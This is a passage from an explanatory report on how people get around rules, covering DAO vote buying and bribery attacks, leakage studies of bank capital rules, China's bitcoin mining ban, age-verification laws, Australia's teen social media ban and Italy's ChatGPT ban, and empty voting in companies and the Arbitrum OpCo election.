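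- Nobody looking at the blockchain can distinguish the sellers from other token holders.

The agreement and the payment happen outside the target DAO, so its other members can't tell how many votes someone has bought or how much money is on offer. A failed attempt may leave no trace. Open vote markets such as LobbyFi, where someone bought votes in an Arbitrum DAO election, at least let other members see that votes are for sale.

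Secrecy about vote buying can do damage even when few members sell their votes. Members who know that a Dark DAO exists may doubt a result even if nobody bought votes. Someone who expects to lose could buy a few votes for the other side and then reveal the purchase to discredit the result.

Under an ordinary secret ballot, a vote seller can take the money and still vote freely. Hiding the votes in a DAO would not give the same protection if members could still prove how they voted, because they could sell that proof along with the vote. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that prevent this. Those systems usually rely on a trusted party or a special procedure to issue each voter's secret key, whereas users of open blockchains generate their own keys.

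The difficulty of organising thousands of illegal purchases also protects public elections. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the Austgen study, notes that the law increasingly allows people to buy shareholders' proxy votes and may well treat DAO votes the same way. Companies already face empty voting, in which people vote shares without bearing the matching financial risk. The cost of taking part offers little protection, since a seller's transaction fees in the 2023 prototype came to less than one cent.

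In 2023, Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders dominated many DAOs and a briber could approach those holders directly.

### Does spreading out ownership make bribery harder?

Austgen and colleagues proposed voting-bloc entropy, a measure of how concentrated power is in a DAO. Counting tokens per account can mislead because one person can open many accounts, and separate holders can vote together. Voting-bloc entropy groups holders who want the same results across a set of votes, then calculates how evenly the tokens are spread among these blocs.

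In the simplest version, the score is −log₂(s), where s is the largest bloc's share of all tokens. A DAO whose largest bloc holds half the tokens scores 1, and the score rises by one each time that share halves. Members who don't care about the results count as a single bloc, because their absence gives others more power. If the holders of half the tokens don't vote, and the small holders who do vote favour a proposal two to one, large holders with 12.6 per cent of all tokens can defeat it.

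Successful bribery joins separate blocs into one, so it generally lowers the score. The researchers also proved that a briber must operate on a larger scale in a more decentralized DAO. An insider whose bloc has 45 per cent of the tokens needs just over 5 per cent more for a majority, while one whose bloc has 10 per cent needs just over 40 per cent more. An outsider has to corrupt more people. The researchers estimate how many by dividing the tokens needed by the size of the largest bloc. This assumes every bloc is that large, so the true number may be much higher.

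These proofs concern how many tokens or people a briber needs, not what the bribery costs. The 2023 study states in one place that decentralization makes bribery cheaper for an outsider and in another that it makes bribery more expensive. Fábrega and colleagues describe the result only in terms of scale.

The DAO example shows how both statements about cost could be true. Bribing a majority costs about $10,200 when it consists of 5,100 small holders and $1.02 million when it consists of 51 large ones. But the buyer also has to find each seller, agree terms and check the vote. Dispersed ownership makes the DAO cheaper to corrupt if this costs less than $200 a seller, and more expensive if it costs more. A Dark DAO lowers the cost of dealing with each seller, which is why Austgen and colleagues expect the threat to grow as DAOs become more decentralized.

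Reforms that give small holders more influence can have the same effect. Under quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens. One holder with 256 tokens gets 16 votes, while 64 holders with four tokens each get 128 votes in total. The small holders' tokens therefore give a buyer eight times as many votes, which are cheaper to buy if the small holders do not raise their prices. They might raise them if they care about the result, because their votes are now more likely to decide it.

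Nobody can observe members' interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimated the blocs from past votes. They tested the method on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote to build consensus before the final one. Blocs should be larger in the final round, and the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from about 58 per cent of the tokens to 63 per cent. A measure based on token balances alone would have missed the change.

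The test is modest because it covers a single DAO and a difference that the voting procedure was designed to produce. The researchers then scored 34 DAOs, sorting each one's members into three groups. The largest of three groups must hold at least a third of the tokens, which limits how decentralized any DAO can appear. The method relies on voting records, so it would also count votes bought with a well-hidden bribe as consensus.

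### Profiting from a system's collapse

Many blockchains rely on incentives for their security. Their designers argue that nobody would attack the system because an attacker would lose more than they gained. Large holders, in particular, would destroy the value of their own tokens.

Ford and Böhme (2019) argue in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* that this reasoning fails once the attacker can make money elsewhere. Suppose an attacker buys $10 million of a system's tokens to disrupt it, and bets $30 million in another market that the token's price will fall. If the attack cuts the price by 60 per cent, the attacker loses $6 million on the tokens and gains $18 million on the bet. Someone who looked only at the system's own records would see the $6 million loss and think the attack irrational.

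The bet is a derivative, so this attack combines two of the previously described ways around a rule. The attacker might also pay bribes out of the expected profit. Austgen and colleagues describe a variant that needs no briber, in which members of a Dark DAO bet against a token together, vote for something that lowers its price and share the winnings.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Anyone can join the system under a pseudonym, so the police cannot easily find an attacker.
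- Someone outside can raise, at least temporarily, an amount comparable to the system's total value.
- The system really does depend on participants not behaving in some self-destructive way. If it would survive such behaviour, it doesn't need the incentive argument in the first place.

The attack does not have to succeed every time, because an attacker who knows that the target is more likely to fail than other traders believe can expect to profit from betting on its failure. Ford and Böhme compare this with investors who bought credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, before the 2008 financial crisis. They present their argument as an informal sketch and do not estimate how often such an attack would be profitable.

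### Budgets, locked stakes and counterincentives

The assumption that an attacker can profit by betting against the system is open to challenge. The attacker needs traders willing to take the other side, and a large bet in a thin market moves the price and attracts attention. Ford and Böhme answer that a careful attacker could build the position gradually, and that derivatives markets develop as a system grows. A small token may be safe because there is nowhere to bet against it, but it loses that protection as it becomes more valuable.

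Locking participants' tokens for a time, so that they bear any fall in price, hurts someone who borrows or buys tokens just before a vote and plans to get rid of them just after. It does little to stop small holders from selling their votes. The members in the DAO example already bear the full $2,000 loss if the proposal passes, and they will still sell for $2. The profit from a large enough bet elsewhere can also offset the loss on locked tokens.

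Some blockchains go further and confiscate the deposits of participants who break the rules, a penalty known as slashing. Others use dilution, withholding newly issued tokens from offenders so that their share of the total shrinks. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) models both penalties for proof-of-stake blockchains, where participants' influence over the ledger depends on how many tokens they hold. Its results depend on what the briber pays for.

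If the briber pays for disobedience whether or not the attack succeeds, universal honesty is unstable without penalties. A participant who takes the bribe while everyone else stays honest keeps both the money and the value of their tokens, because the attack fails. If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, universal honesty and universal bribery are both stable. When everyone else is honest, a participant who accepts the bribe earns nothing because the attack fails. When everyone else has accepted, a participant who refuses gives up the bribe and the attack still succeeds.

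Slashing and dilution can make honesty stable when the briber pays only for disobedience. But Karakostas and colleagues also found a stable outcome in which everyone takes the bribe. The more the attack lowers the token's price, the less this outcome costs the briber to sustain, because the penalty is a loss of those same tokens. If a participant has locked up 100 tokens worth $10 each, losing them normally costs $1,000, but it costs only $100 if a successful attack cuts the price by 90 per cent. A participant who expects everyone else to take part therefore needs a much smaller bribe.

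An attacker who has bet against the token profits when its price collapses, so deposits held in the token offer the least protection when the attacker has the most to gain. A deposit in dollars or another outside asset would keep its value.

Slashing also needs an offence the system can identify, such as approving two conflicting versions of the ledger, but a DAO member who votes for a ruinous proposal has broken no rule. Confiscating tokens from members who voted for proposals that turned out badly would punish honest mistakes along with bribery and discourage voting.

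Large systems seldom suffer many attacks of this kind, even when models suggest the attacks would be profitable. Ford and Böhme think that risk aversion and other frictions probably explain this, so a lack of attacks is weak evidence that a system's incentives are sound. They allow that an open system could be secure if most participants behaved honestly after joining, even if money had attracted them. Its security would then depend on those participants staying honest when offered bribes.

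They also exclude systems whose members have verified identities and contracts with one another, and national digital currencies whose users the police can trace. In those systems a court can order the attacker to pay damages larger than the profit from the outside bet.

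## Before-and-after studies of banks, bitcoin mining, websites and chatbots

To measure how much activity a rule displaces, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among people the rule affects with the change among similar people it doesn't. If programmers' output falls by 8 per cent in a country that bans a tool and rises by 2 per cent in neighbouring countries, the estimated effect of the ban is minus 10 percentage points. This assumes that without the ban, output would have changed by the same percentage in all these countries. Where no neighbour is a good match, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places that followed the same path as the affected one before the rule began.

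Both methods need data on activity that the rule doesn't cover. The Bank of England collects figures from banks that British capital rules don't cover, so economists have a good estimate of leakage in British lending. Bitcoin miners, visitors to pornography sites and users of a banned chatbot can all disguise where they are, so the estimates for them are rougher.

### UK capital requirements

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Capital costs more than deposits, so a bank facing a higher minimum tends to lend less. From 1998 to 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum for each bank it supervised, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk. The average was 10.8 per cent and the highest was 23. The minimums applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. Foreign banks'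 branches in Britain instead followed their home countries' rules, which typically required 8 per cent.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches, using unpublished records of 132 changes in banks' minimum capital requirements. They first compared lending growth at banks whose minimum changed with growth at other regulated banks, adjusting for demand in the industries each bank served. When the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) raised a bank's minimum by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year.

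They then compared each branch's lending growth with that of the regulated banks that lent to the same industries, counting only the changes in those banks' lending that the capital requirements explained. For each percentage-point fall in the regulated banks' lending growth, the branches' lending growth rose by about three percentage points.

The branches were much smaller, so this rise offset only part of the loss. The average regulated bank's quarterly lending was £9.5 billion, so a 1 per cent cut across 104 banks comes to about £9.9 billion. The average branch's was £630 million, so a 3 per cent rise across 173 branches comes to about £3.3 billion, which gives a leakage rate of about 33 per cent. Aiyar and colleagues estimated the branches' response in six ways, and the results imply leakage of between about 30 and 36 per cent.

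The estimate would be wrong if the FSA tended to raise requirements at banks that were about to lend less anyway. Aiyar and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because FSA reviews concentrated on organisation, systems and reporting rather than on the state of a bank's loans. Changes in a bank's bad-debt write-offs also did not predict changes in its minimum requirement. They accept that they can't rule the problem out completely.

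Total leakage from these requirements is probably at least a third, since British companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. But the study measures what happened when the FSA tightened the rules for one bank at a time. A bank that faces a higher minimum than its competitors may cut lending more than it would if the minimum rose for everyone.

London's position as a financial centre also affects the result. Foreign branches made up 173 of the 277 banks in the sample and did at least 40 per cent of the lending in four industries. A country with few foreign branches would have less leakage through them. The study also leaves out loans to households, more than 99 per cent of which came from 15 banks. Aiyar and colleagues warn against applying their figure to other countries or later periods.

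Some banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that these groups moved loans from the regulated subsidiary to the unregulated branch when the subsidiary's minimum changed. This shift was larger than the one between unrelated banks. Moving a loan within a group is easy because the customer doesn't have to find a new lender.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

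The bitcoin network's hashrate, or computing power, is the number of guesses that miners' specialised machines make each second as they compete to earn new coins. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. China had the largest share of the world's hashrate until 2021, when the authorities began closing mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the ban to June, while Forkast describes a series of crackdowns that led to a blanket ban in September.

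Bitcoin's design makes it easy for outsiders to replace lost production. The network issues roughly the same number of new coins a day however many machines take part, so when Chinese machines shut down, each remaining miner earned more. This gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand and the owners of idle Chinese machines a reason to ship them abroad.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance maps bitcoin mining using location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. According to its figures, China's mining power fell to zero in July and August 2021, then returned to 30.47 exahashes per second in September. By January 2022 China had 21.11 per cent of the world total, behind the United States with 37.84 per cent and ahead of Kazakhstan with 13.22 per cent.

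China's reported zero share of bitcoin mining is hard to believe. If every machine ran at 100 trillion guesses a second, about as fast as good new models then on sale, reaching 30 EH/s would take roughly 300,000 machines. Miners could hardly have installed that many in a month during a crackdown. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports the more plausible explanation that miners hid behind foreign proxy servers until they thought it safe to stop. The Cambridge centre acknowledged that its method was "theoretically vulnerable to deliberate obfuscation", according to Cryptonewz's *China’s Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%*. The data also come from only a few pools, including BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket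 Ban*.

Hidden miners distort both parts of the leakage rate, which is the rise in mining abroad divided by the fall at home. Suppose a country bans 100 mining machines, and the owners move 40 abroad, switch off 30 and keep 30 running at home through foreign proxies. The map will show a fall of 100 at home and a rise of 70 abroad, or 70 per cent leakage. The true fall is 70 and the true rise is 40, or 57 per cent leakage. An official who relied on the map would also think that no domestic mines were left to find, because it counts the hidden machines as having moved abroad.

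The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reports that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling steadily between April 2020 and April 2021, before the ban, as institutional investment in North American mining grew. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of that decline to the ban. There is also no good comparison group, because a shutdown in one country changes what miners earn in all the others.

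These gaps rule out a reliable leakage rate, but the world total shows that China's ban did not keep global mining capacity down for long, whatever it did to mining within China. Cambridge centre figures reported by NewsBTC put Canada at 11.54 EH/s in August 2021, or 9.55 per cent of the network, and 12.15 EH/s in January 2022, or 6.48 per cent. These figures imply that the whole network grew from about 121 to 188 EH/s in five months.

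The latest estimate, which Bitcoin News took from a map by the mining company Luxor four years after the ban, puts China's share at 14.06 per cent, or 145 EH/s, behind the United States and Russia. The share is a third lower than in January 2022, but the computing power is more than three times as large. China's covert miners now appear to have more capacity than the entire world had in August 2021. This doesn't show that Chinese mining uses more electricity than it did, because newer machines do more work per unit of electricity and Luxor's figures may not be comparable with Cambridge's.

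Whether the ban failed depends on its aim. It may have reduced financial risk in China by pushing out a large part of the industry, but it may also have increased pollution. NewsBTC quotes the Cambridge centre on research suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint, though the site dismisses the claim as an unfounded rumour. If the research is right, leakage measured in emissions exceeded 100 per cent, as in the earlier example of steel mills.

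Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving AI computing abroad. Both need specialised chips, buildings and cheap electricity, and owners can ship the chips to another country. But mining machines work independently and exchange little data, so a miner can spread them across many small sites and hide them. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips with very fast connections, usually in one place or a few, so a training cluster takes longer to rebuild abroad and is easier to notice. Miners also have no customers to lose by moving. The speed of the 2021 shift in mining is therefore better read as an upper limit for large training runs than as a forecast. It is a closer guide to smaller AI workloads that a company can split among many sites.

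### Age checks on pornography websites

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023, and 24 other US states have since passed similar laws. Visitors typically have to upload a government identity document or give card details. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors in most of these states. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech owner, kept operating without checks.

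*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to compare states that had passed age-verification laws with synthetic controls built from states that hadn't. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51 per cent. Searches for the main non-complying site had risen by 48.1 per cent, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, by 23.6 per cent. The researchers registered their plan in advance and got similar results when they repeated the analysis under many different assumptions.

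The percentages can't be combined into a leakage rate because they have different bases. If the complying site began with 1,000 searches and the other with 500, a 51 per cent fall would remove 510 searches and a 48.1 per cent rise would add about 240. Google assigns searches to states by internet address, so someone who searches through a VPN may appear to be in another state or country.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using data from Comscore, which pays or rewards people to install tracking software on their devices. The panel had about 550,000 US users between 2022 and 2024. Comscore recorded how long each device spent on each site and knew where its owner lived, whether or not the owner used a VPN. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16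 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, although the site had blocked all visitors in most of these states. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 46 per cent to VPNs. Before the closures, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites, including 2.29 minutes on sites that never complied. The table shows what happened to the other 2.39 minutes, which were spent on sites that did comply.

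| What happened to time on complying sites | Minutes a week per device | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to non-complying sites | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

The leakage rate depends on whether VPN users' viewing counts as inside the rule. If it does, time on complying sites fell by 0.98 minutes and time on non-complying sites rose by 0.49, so leakage is 50 per cent. Counting it as outside activity, because the rule did not cover VPN connections, raises leakage to about 80 per cent. Either way, total time on the 25 sites fell by about 10 per cent. Even before anyone changed their behaviour, the rule in practice reached only about half of the viewing because some sites did not comply.

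The VPN figure is inferred, because the data don't record which visits used a VPN. Some people who opened Pornhub may have seen only the notice that it was closed, and Comscore may have placed some devices in the wrong state. Brown and colleagues think these errors are small, partly because the effect did not grow as users learned about the closures.

The panel is also unrepresentative of the public, because desktop computers make up 87 per cent of its devices, whereas Pornhub reports that 92 per cent of its US visits come from mobile devices. Comscore can't track private browsing and collects no data on devices that belong to minors, whom the laws are supposed to protect. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, but desktop viewing fell further in households with children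 than in those without.

### Britain's age checks and Australia's social media ban

Britain's equivalent duties took effect in July 2025. In June 2026, all ten of the most popular pornography sites had age checks, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), which Ofcom, the communications regulator, prepared for Parliament. Of the top 100, 64 had checks and another ten blocked British visitors. But no more than a quarter of small sites had checks.

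Pornhub said that its UK visitors had fallen by 77 per cent, a figure the BBC could not verify (*Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*). Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half. Neither figure includes people who connect through a VPN and appear to be abroad. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that this omission could be large. Nearly half of the viewing time continued in the states that Pornhub had blocked, but a count based on internet addresses would have shown almost no visitors from those states.

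Ofcom tracked estimated traffic at 58 sites. Visits fell sharply at those that introduced checks, while overall traffic at those without them stayed roughly level. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. This looks like modest leakage, but the sample is a tiny share of the roughly 21,000 adult sites in Ofcom's data, and visitors who left may have spread across sites it did not track. Ofcom also had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the checks from other changes.

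A rule's coverage can shrink without any site changing its policy. The number of top-100 sites with age checks has declined since January 2026 because sites without checks have attracted more visitors and moved up the ranking. Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 services, and 73 per cent of them had introduced checks or blocked British users. But Ofcom still has to find and pursue each newly popular site separately.

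Ofcom has direct evidence on children, which the American studies lack. It measured the internet use of 8- to 14-year-olds for a month and found that 8 per cent had visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and 87 per cent of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. But 47 per cent of the sites they visited had no checks. In a separate survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5 per cent said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach age-restricted content or features, though some users may not have admitted it. Ofcom concludes that the checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector.

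In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on ten social media platforms. Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep under-16s out, but the children face none. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 507 teenagers taken three to four months later. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8 per cent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of 16- to 18-year-olds, whom the ban doesn't cover. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, the ban stopped about 27 per cent of those who would have used the platforms.

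That assumption probably makes the ban look more effective than it was, because use among the older teenagers rose with age even where no ban applied. Using American 14- and 15-year-olds as the comparison gives 35 per cent, but they differ from Australians in other ways. The researchers also asked the question in a way that concealed individual answers, to check whether respondents were hiding their use, and got almost the same rate, 64.5 per cent. Bursztyn founded a company that sells digital wellness tools and Duckworth advises it. Both hold shares, and they report that the company had no role in the research.

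Other surveys found even less change. The Australian regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 families and found that the share of teenagers using social media fell from 86 to 81 per cent, as reported in The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. A study in the medical journal *The BMJ* surveyed 408 adolescents in New South Wales before the ban and three months after. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used the covered platforms, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. Surveys like these don't need older teenagers as a comparison group, but they can't separate the ban's effect from that of seasonal changes such as the summer holidays.

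Very little of this is leakage in the strict sense. The ban's legal coverage was broad, but the platforms had not removed the accounts of 64 per cent of the 14- and 15-year-olds in Bursztyn and colleagues' survey, so most of these children had no need to go elsewhere. Teenagers who needed a workaround mostly gave a false age or used a relative's account, and 30 per cent used a VPN.

People also return to a platform because their friends are on it. The banned teenagers believed that about 30 per cent of their peers were complying, and on average they said that 68 per cent would have to comply before they did so themselves. From the distribution of these answers, Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that compliance would settle at around 15 per cent unless something else changed. This projection relies on what teenagers said they would do, so it is less certain than the survey's measure of current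 use.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban and scientists without access

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the system. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. The ban let economists study the effects of a country suddenly losing an AI tool that its neighbours keep.

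Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Using synthetic controls on daily data for Google searches and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, they also found a significant increase in Italian use of tools for bypassing censorship. They conclude that programmers quickly found ways past the ban but lost work while doing so.

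Programmers' output may also have recovered because they switched to AI tools the ban did not cover. A follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), points out that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still available. A programmer whose output recovered might have been using ChatGPT through a VPN, a different AI tool or no AI at all. Output data can't distinguish these cases, and the increase in Tor use doesn't show how many of the new users were programmers. The study also doesn't measure how much ChatGPT use fell, which is needed to calculate a leakage rate.

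*Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, estimates that developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent immediately afterwards, much less than the earlier estimate of 50 per cent. The gap is a reason to be cautious about both figures, since such estimates depend heavily on which developers and days a researcher includes and on how output is counted.

*Beyond Code* also explains that VPN use makes such estimates too small, because the Italian group includes people who still have ChatGPT, and their unchanged output pulls the group's average change towards zero. If 30 per cent of the developers who relied on ChatGPT got round the ban, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would imply a fall of about 12.4 per cent among those who did not. A researcher who overlooks this could conclude that a ban did little harm when many people had evaded it.

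Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy's *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) examined longer restrictions by looking for signs of ChatGPT's writing style in scientific papers posted online before journal publication. It compared countries where scientists had legal access to ChatGPT with countries where they did not, such as China. In the full sample of 15,299 papers from one archive, estimated use was 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without legal access.

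This comparison doesn't show that the restriction raised use, because many scientists without access write in English as a second language and so have more reason to ask a chatbot to polish their writing. The result also depends on which papers are included. In a smaller sample of 2,220 papers, which the researchers label "clean", use was 2.1 percentage points lower in countries without access, a difference that is not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 4.7 points lower to half a point higher. Against a baseline of only 5.5 per cent, that range is compatible with both a restriction that did nothing and one that blocked most use. The full sample is better evidence that many scientists got around the restriction.

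Both sets of results cover 2023, when people who lost access to ChatGPT had only a few alternatives. People blocked from one chatbot today would have far more.

### Why leakage differs between the cases

Only the bank and US website studies measure both the fall in activity covered by a rule and the rise in activity outside it. For the other studies, the table gives the nearest available measure of how much activity continued.

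| Case | Leakage or continued activity | Cost of getting round the rule | Substitutes | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank capital, 1998–2007 | About 33% leakage, probably a lower bound | Moderate: a borrower needs a new lender | Foreign branches in the same city | The regulated bank |
| China's mining ban, 2021 | No reliable rate; 21% of world hashrate seven months later | High to move machines, low to disguise location | Miners anywhere in the world | The miner |
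| US age checks, 2023–24 | 50% leakage, or about 80% counting VPN viewing as outside | Very low | Large sites that ignored the law | The site |
| Australia's under-16 ban, 2025–26 | 65% to 94% of expected use continued | Very low | Often unnecessary, as many accounts stayed open | The platform |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | No rate; output recovered after two business days | Very low | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a VPN | The provider |

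The two measured leakage rates differ in the direction the earlier model predicts. A company that loses its bank loan has to persuade another lender to assess its business, while a viewer can open another website in seconds. But with only two cases, other differences between banking and pornography could explain the gap equally well.

Access to a single service is hard to restrict partly because people can switch to substitutes. Italy's ban left other AI tools available, and the American laws had little effect on sites that refused to comply. The capital requirements had fewer gaps because they covered every large domestic lender, and because bonds and foreign loans are poor substitutes for local bank loans, especially for small companies.

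Penalties influence the people and companies that face them. Pornhub had a prominent name to protect and withdrew, while its less visible rivals in the Czech Republic relied on the difficulty of suing a foreign company. Viewers and Australian teenagers faced no penalty, so their decision depended only on whether a workaround was less trouble than complying. Chinese miners risked punishment, but many stayed because they could hide. Penalties therefore add little when the authorities can't find the users they want to punish, or when they can punish one provider but another is out of reach.

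## Records of borrowed and bought votes in companies and DAOs

Evidence of vote buying comes from securities filings, lawsuits and, for DAOs, votes recorded on blockchains, because vote buying causes no measurable fall in activity. The record for companies is longer because investors were separating a share's vote from its financial risk well before the first DAO.

### Empty voting in companies

A company fixes a record date, usually some weeks before a shareholder meeting. Whoever owns a share on that date may vote it, even after selling it. A share loan transfers ownership, so the lender, often a pension fund or an index fund, gives up the vote in return for a fee. An investor can therefore borrow a million shares the day before the record date, return them the day after and still vote them at the meeting.

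Hedging can separate votes from risk for much longer. Suppose an investor buys a million shares at $20 and signs a contract under which a bank covers any fall in the price and collects any rise. The investor then has a million votes but no financial stake in the company. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, called this empty voting. They called the reverse position hidden ownership, in which an investor gains and loses with the share price through a contract but does not appear as a shareholder. Such an investor can often turn the contract into shares, and so gain votes, when a meeting approaches.

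Their leading example was the hedge fund Perry Capital. In 2004 Mylan Laboratories, an American maker of generic medicines, agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals for about $4 billion in Mylan shares. Perry held 7 million King shares, which would rise in value if the deal closed. When some Mylan shareholders objected to the price, Perry bought 9.9 per cent of Mylan and hedged the position with banks, which gave it almost a tenth of the votes with little exposure to Mylan's share price. The more Mylan overpaid, the more Perry would make on its King shares.

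The companies abandoned the merger in 2005 before Mylan's shareholders voted, so nobody found out whether Perry's votes would have decided the outcome. No rule prohibited voting hedged shares, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accused Perry of reporting its stake too late. Perry paid $150,000 in 2009 to settle the case.

The dispute over the railway company CSX concerned hidden ownership. TCI, a London hedge fund that wanted changes at CSX, kept its direct holding below 5 per cent, the level above which US law requires an investor to disclose a stake. Cash-settled swaps with several banks also gave it the gains and losses on roughly 14 per cent of the company. These swaps pay the change in share price and never deliver shares, so TCI maintained that it owned nothing it had to disclose. But banks usually protect themselves by buying the matching shares,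 which they can sell to the client when the contract ends.

In June 2008 federal judge Lewis Kaplan held that TCI had used the swaps to evade the disclosure rules, so he treated it as the owner of the banks' matching shares. He also found that TCI had formed an undisclosed group with another fund, 3G. But he declined to stop the funds from voting, and they won four seats on CSX's board. In 2011 the appeals judges disagreed on whether a swap makes its holder an owner and left the question open.

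Lawsuits and investigations reveal only the cases that someone had a reason to pursue. In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, Christoffersen, Geczy, Musto and Reed (2007) looked for vote trading in ordinary records of share loans. They found that borrowing jumped on voting record dates but that the average borrower paid nothing extra for the vote, as the earlier models predict when a single holder's vote is very unlikely to change the result. Vote trading was heavier at companies that were performing badly, especially when the contest was close. Heavier trading was associated with more support for shareholders' proposals and less for management's.

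Christoffersen and colleagues think this pattern arises because shareholders with little information pass their votes to people who know more, which would improve decisions. But an investor in Perry's position can also get votes for free, and a rare meeting where a borrower wanted the company to make a mistake would barely change an average across thousands of meetings.

Since these cases, regulators have mostly extended disclosure requirements and left voting rules unchanged. Britain has required investors to report large cash-settled derivative positions since 2009, and EU rules have counted them since 2015. In 2023 the SEC gave investors who seek influence over a company five business days, instead of ten days, to report a stake above 5 per cent. It had proposed treating many holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares, but instead issued guidance that a holder counts as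 an owner if, for example, the contract gives them power over the shares or is part of a scheme to avoid reporting. Since 2024 American mutual funds have had to report how many of their shares they voted and how many they had lent out and not recalled. An investor who borrows 4 per cent of a company for two days around the record date usually still does not have to report it.

### The Arbitrum election of April 2025

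On a blockchain, by contrast, people can sell votes in public. Holders of the ARB token govern Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, the blockchain on which many of the largest DAOs run. In early 2025 they were setting up an operating company, OpCo, to run the DAO's programmes, and they held an election in which twelve candidates stood for the three seats on its oversight committee. Voters could split their tokens among several candidates, and the voting site hid their choices until the vote closed.

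The DAO already had a rule to stop candidates from voting themselves into office. Candidates could put no more than a third of their voting power on themselves, and no more than they gave to any other candidate, or they would be disqualified (Goverland's *OpCo* reproduces the terms). The rule covered the votes that candidates were known to control, but not a market that sold votes to anyone with an account.

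LobbyFi ran that market. ARB pays its holders no income, so some of them assign their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of what buyers pay, and they can withdraw at any time. LobbyFi sells the votes as a single bloc, one proposal at a time, either at a fixed price or by auction between the competing sides. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi generally charges 1 per cent of the expected gain when a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary. For other proposals, it tries to charge less than it would cost to get the votes another way, such as by borrowing tokens.

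An account called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the use of 19.3 million votes in an Arbitrum DAO committee election, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. That was about 0.15 per cent of the value of the underlying tokens, which were worth more than $6.5 million. In an earlier sale, 20.1 million votes went for 0.0652 ETH, under $150.

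The buyer used the votes to support Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he had not asked for them and called vote buying "underpriced and risky". A committee member could earn up to about 66 ETH over a year, 13 times the price of the votes. The blockchain records which account paid, but not who controlled that account or what that person hoped to gain.

Goverland's tally puts Schiarizzi fourth, although CryptoSlate's report implies that the purchase won him a seat. The table lists the six leading candidates and is based on the assumption that all the bought votes went to Schiarizzi.

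| Candidate | Votes (millions) | Votes without the purchase (millions) | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.6 | 54.6 | Yes |
| A.J. Warner | 50.2 | 50.2 | Yes |
| Frisson | 40.7 | 40.7 | Yes |
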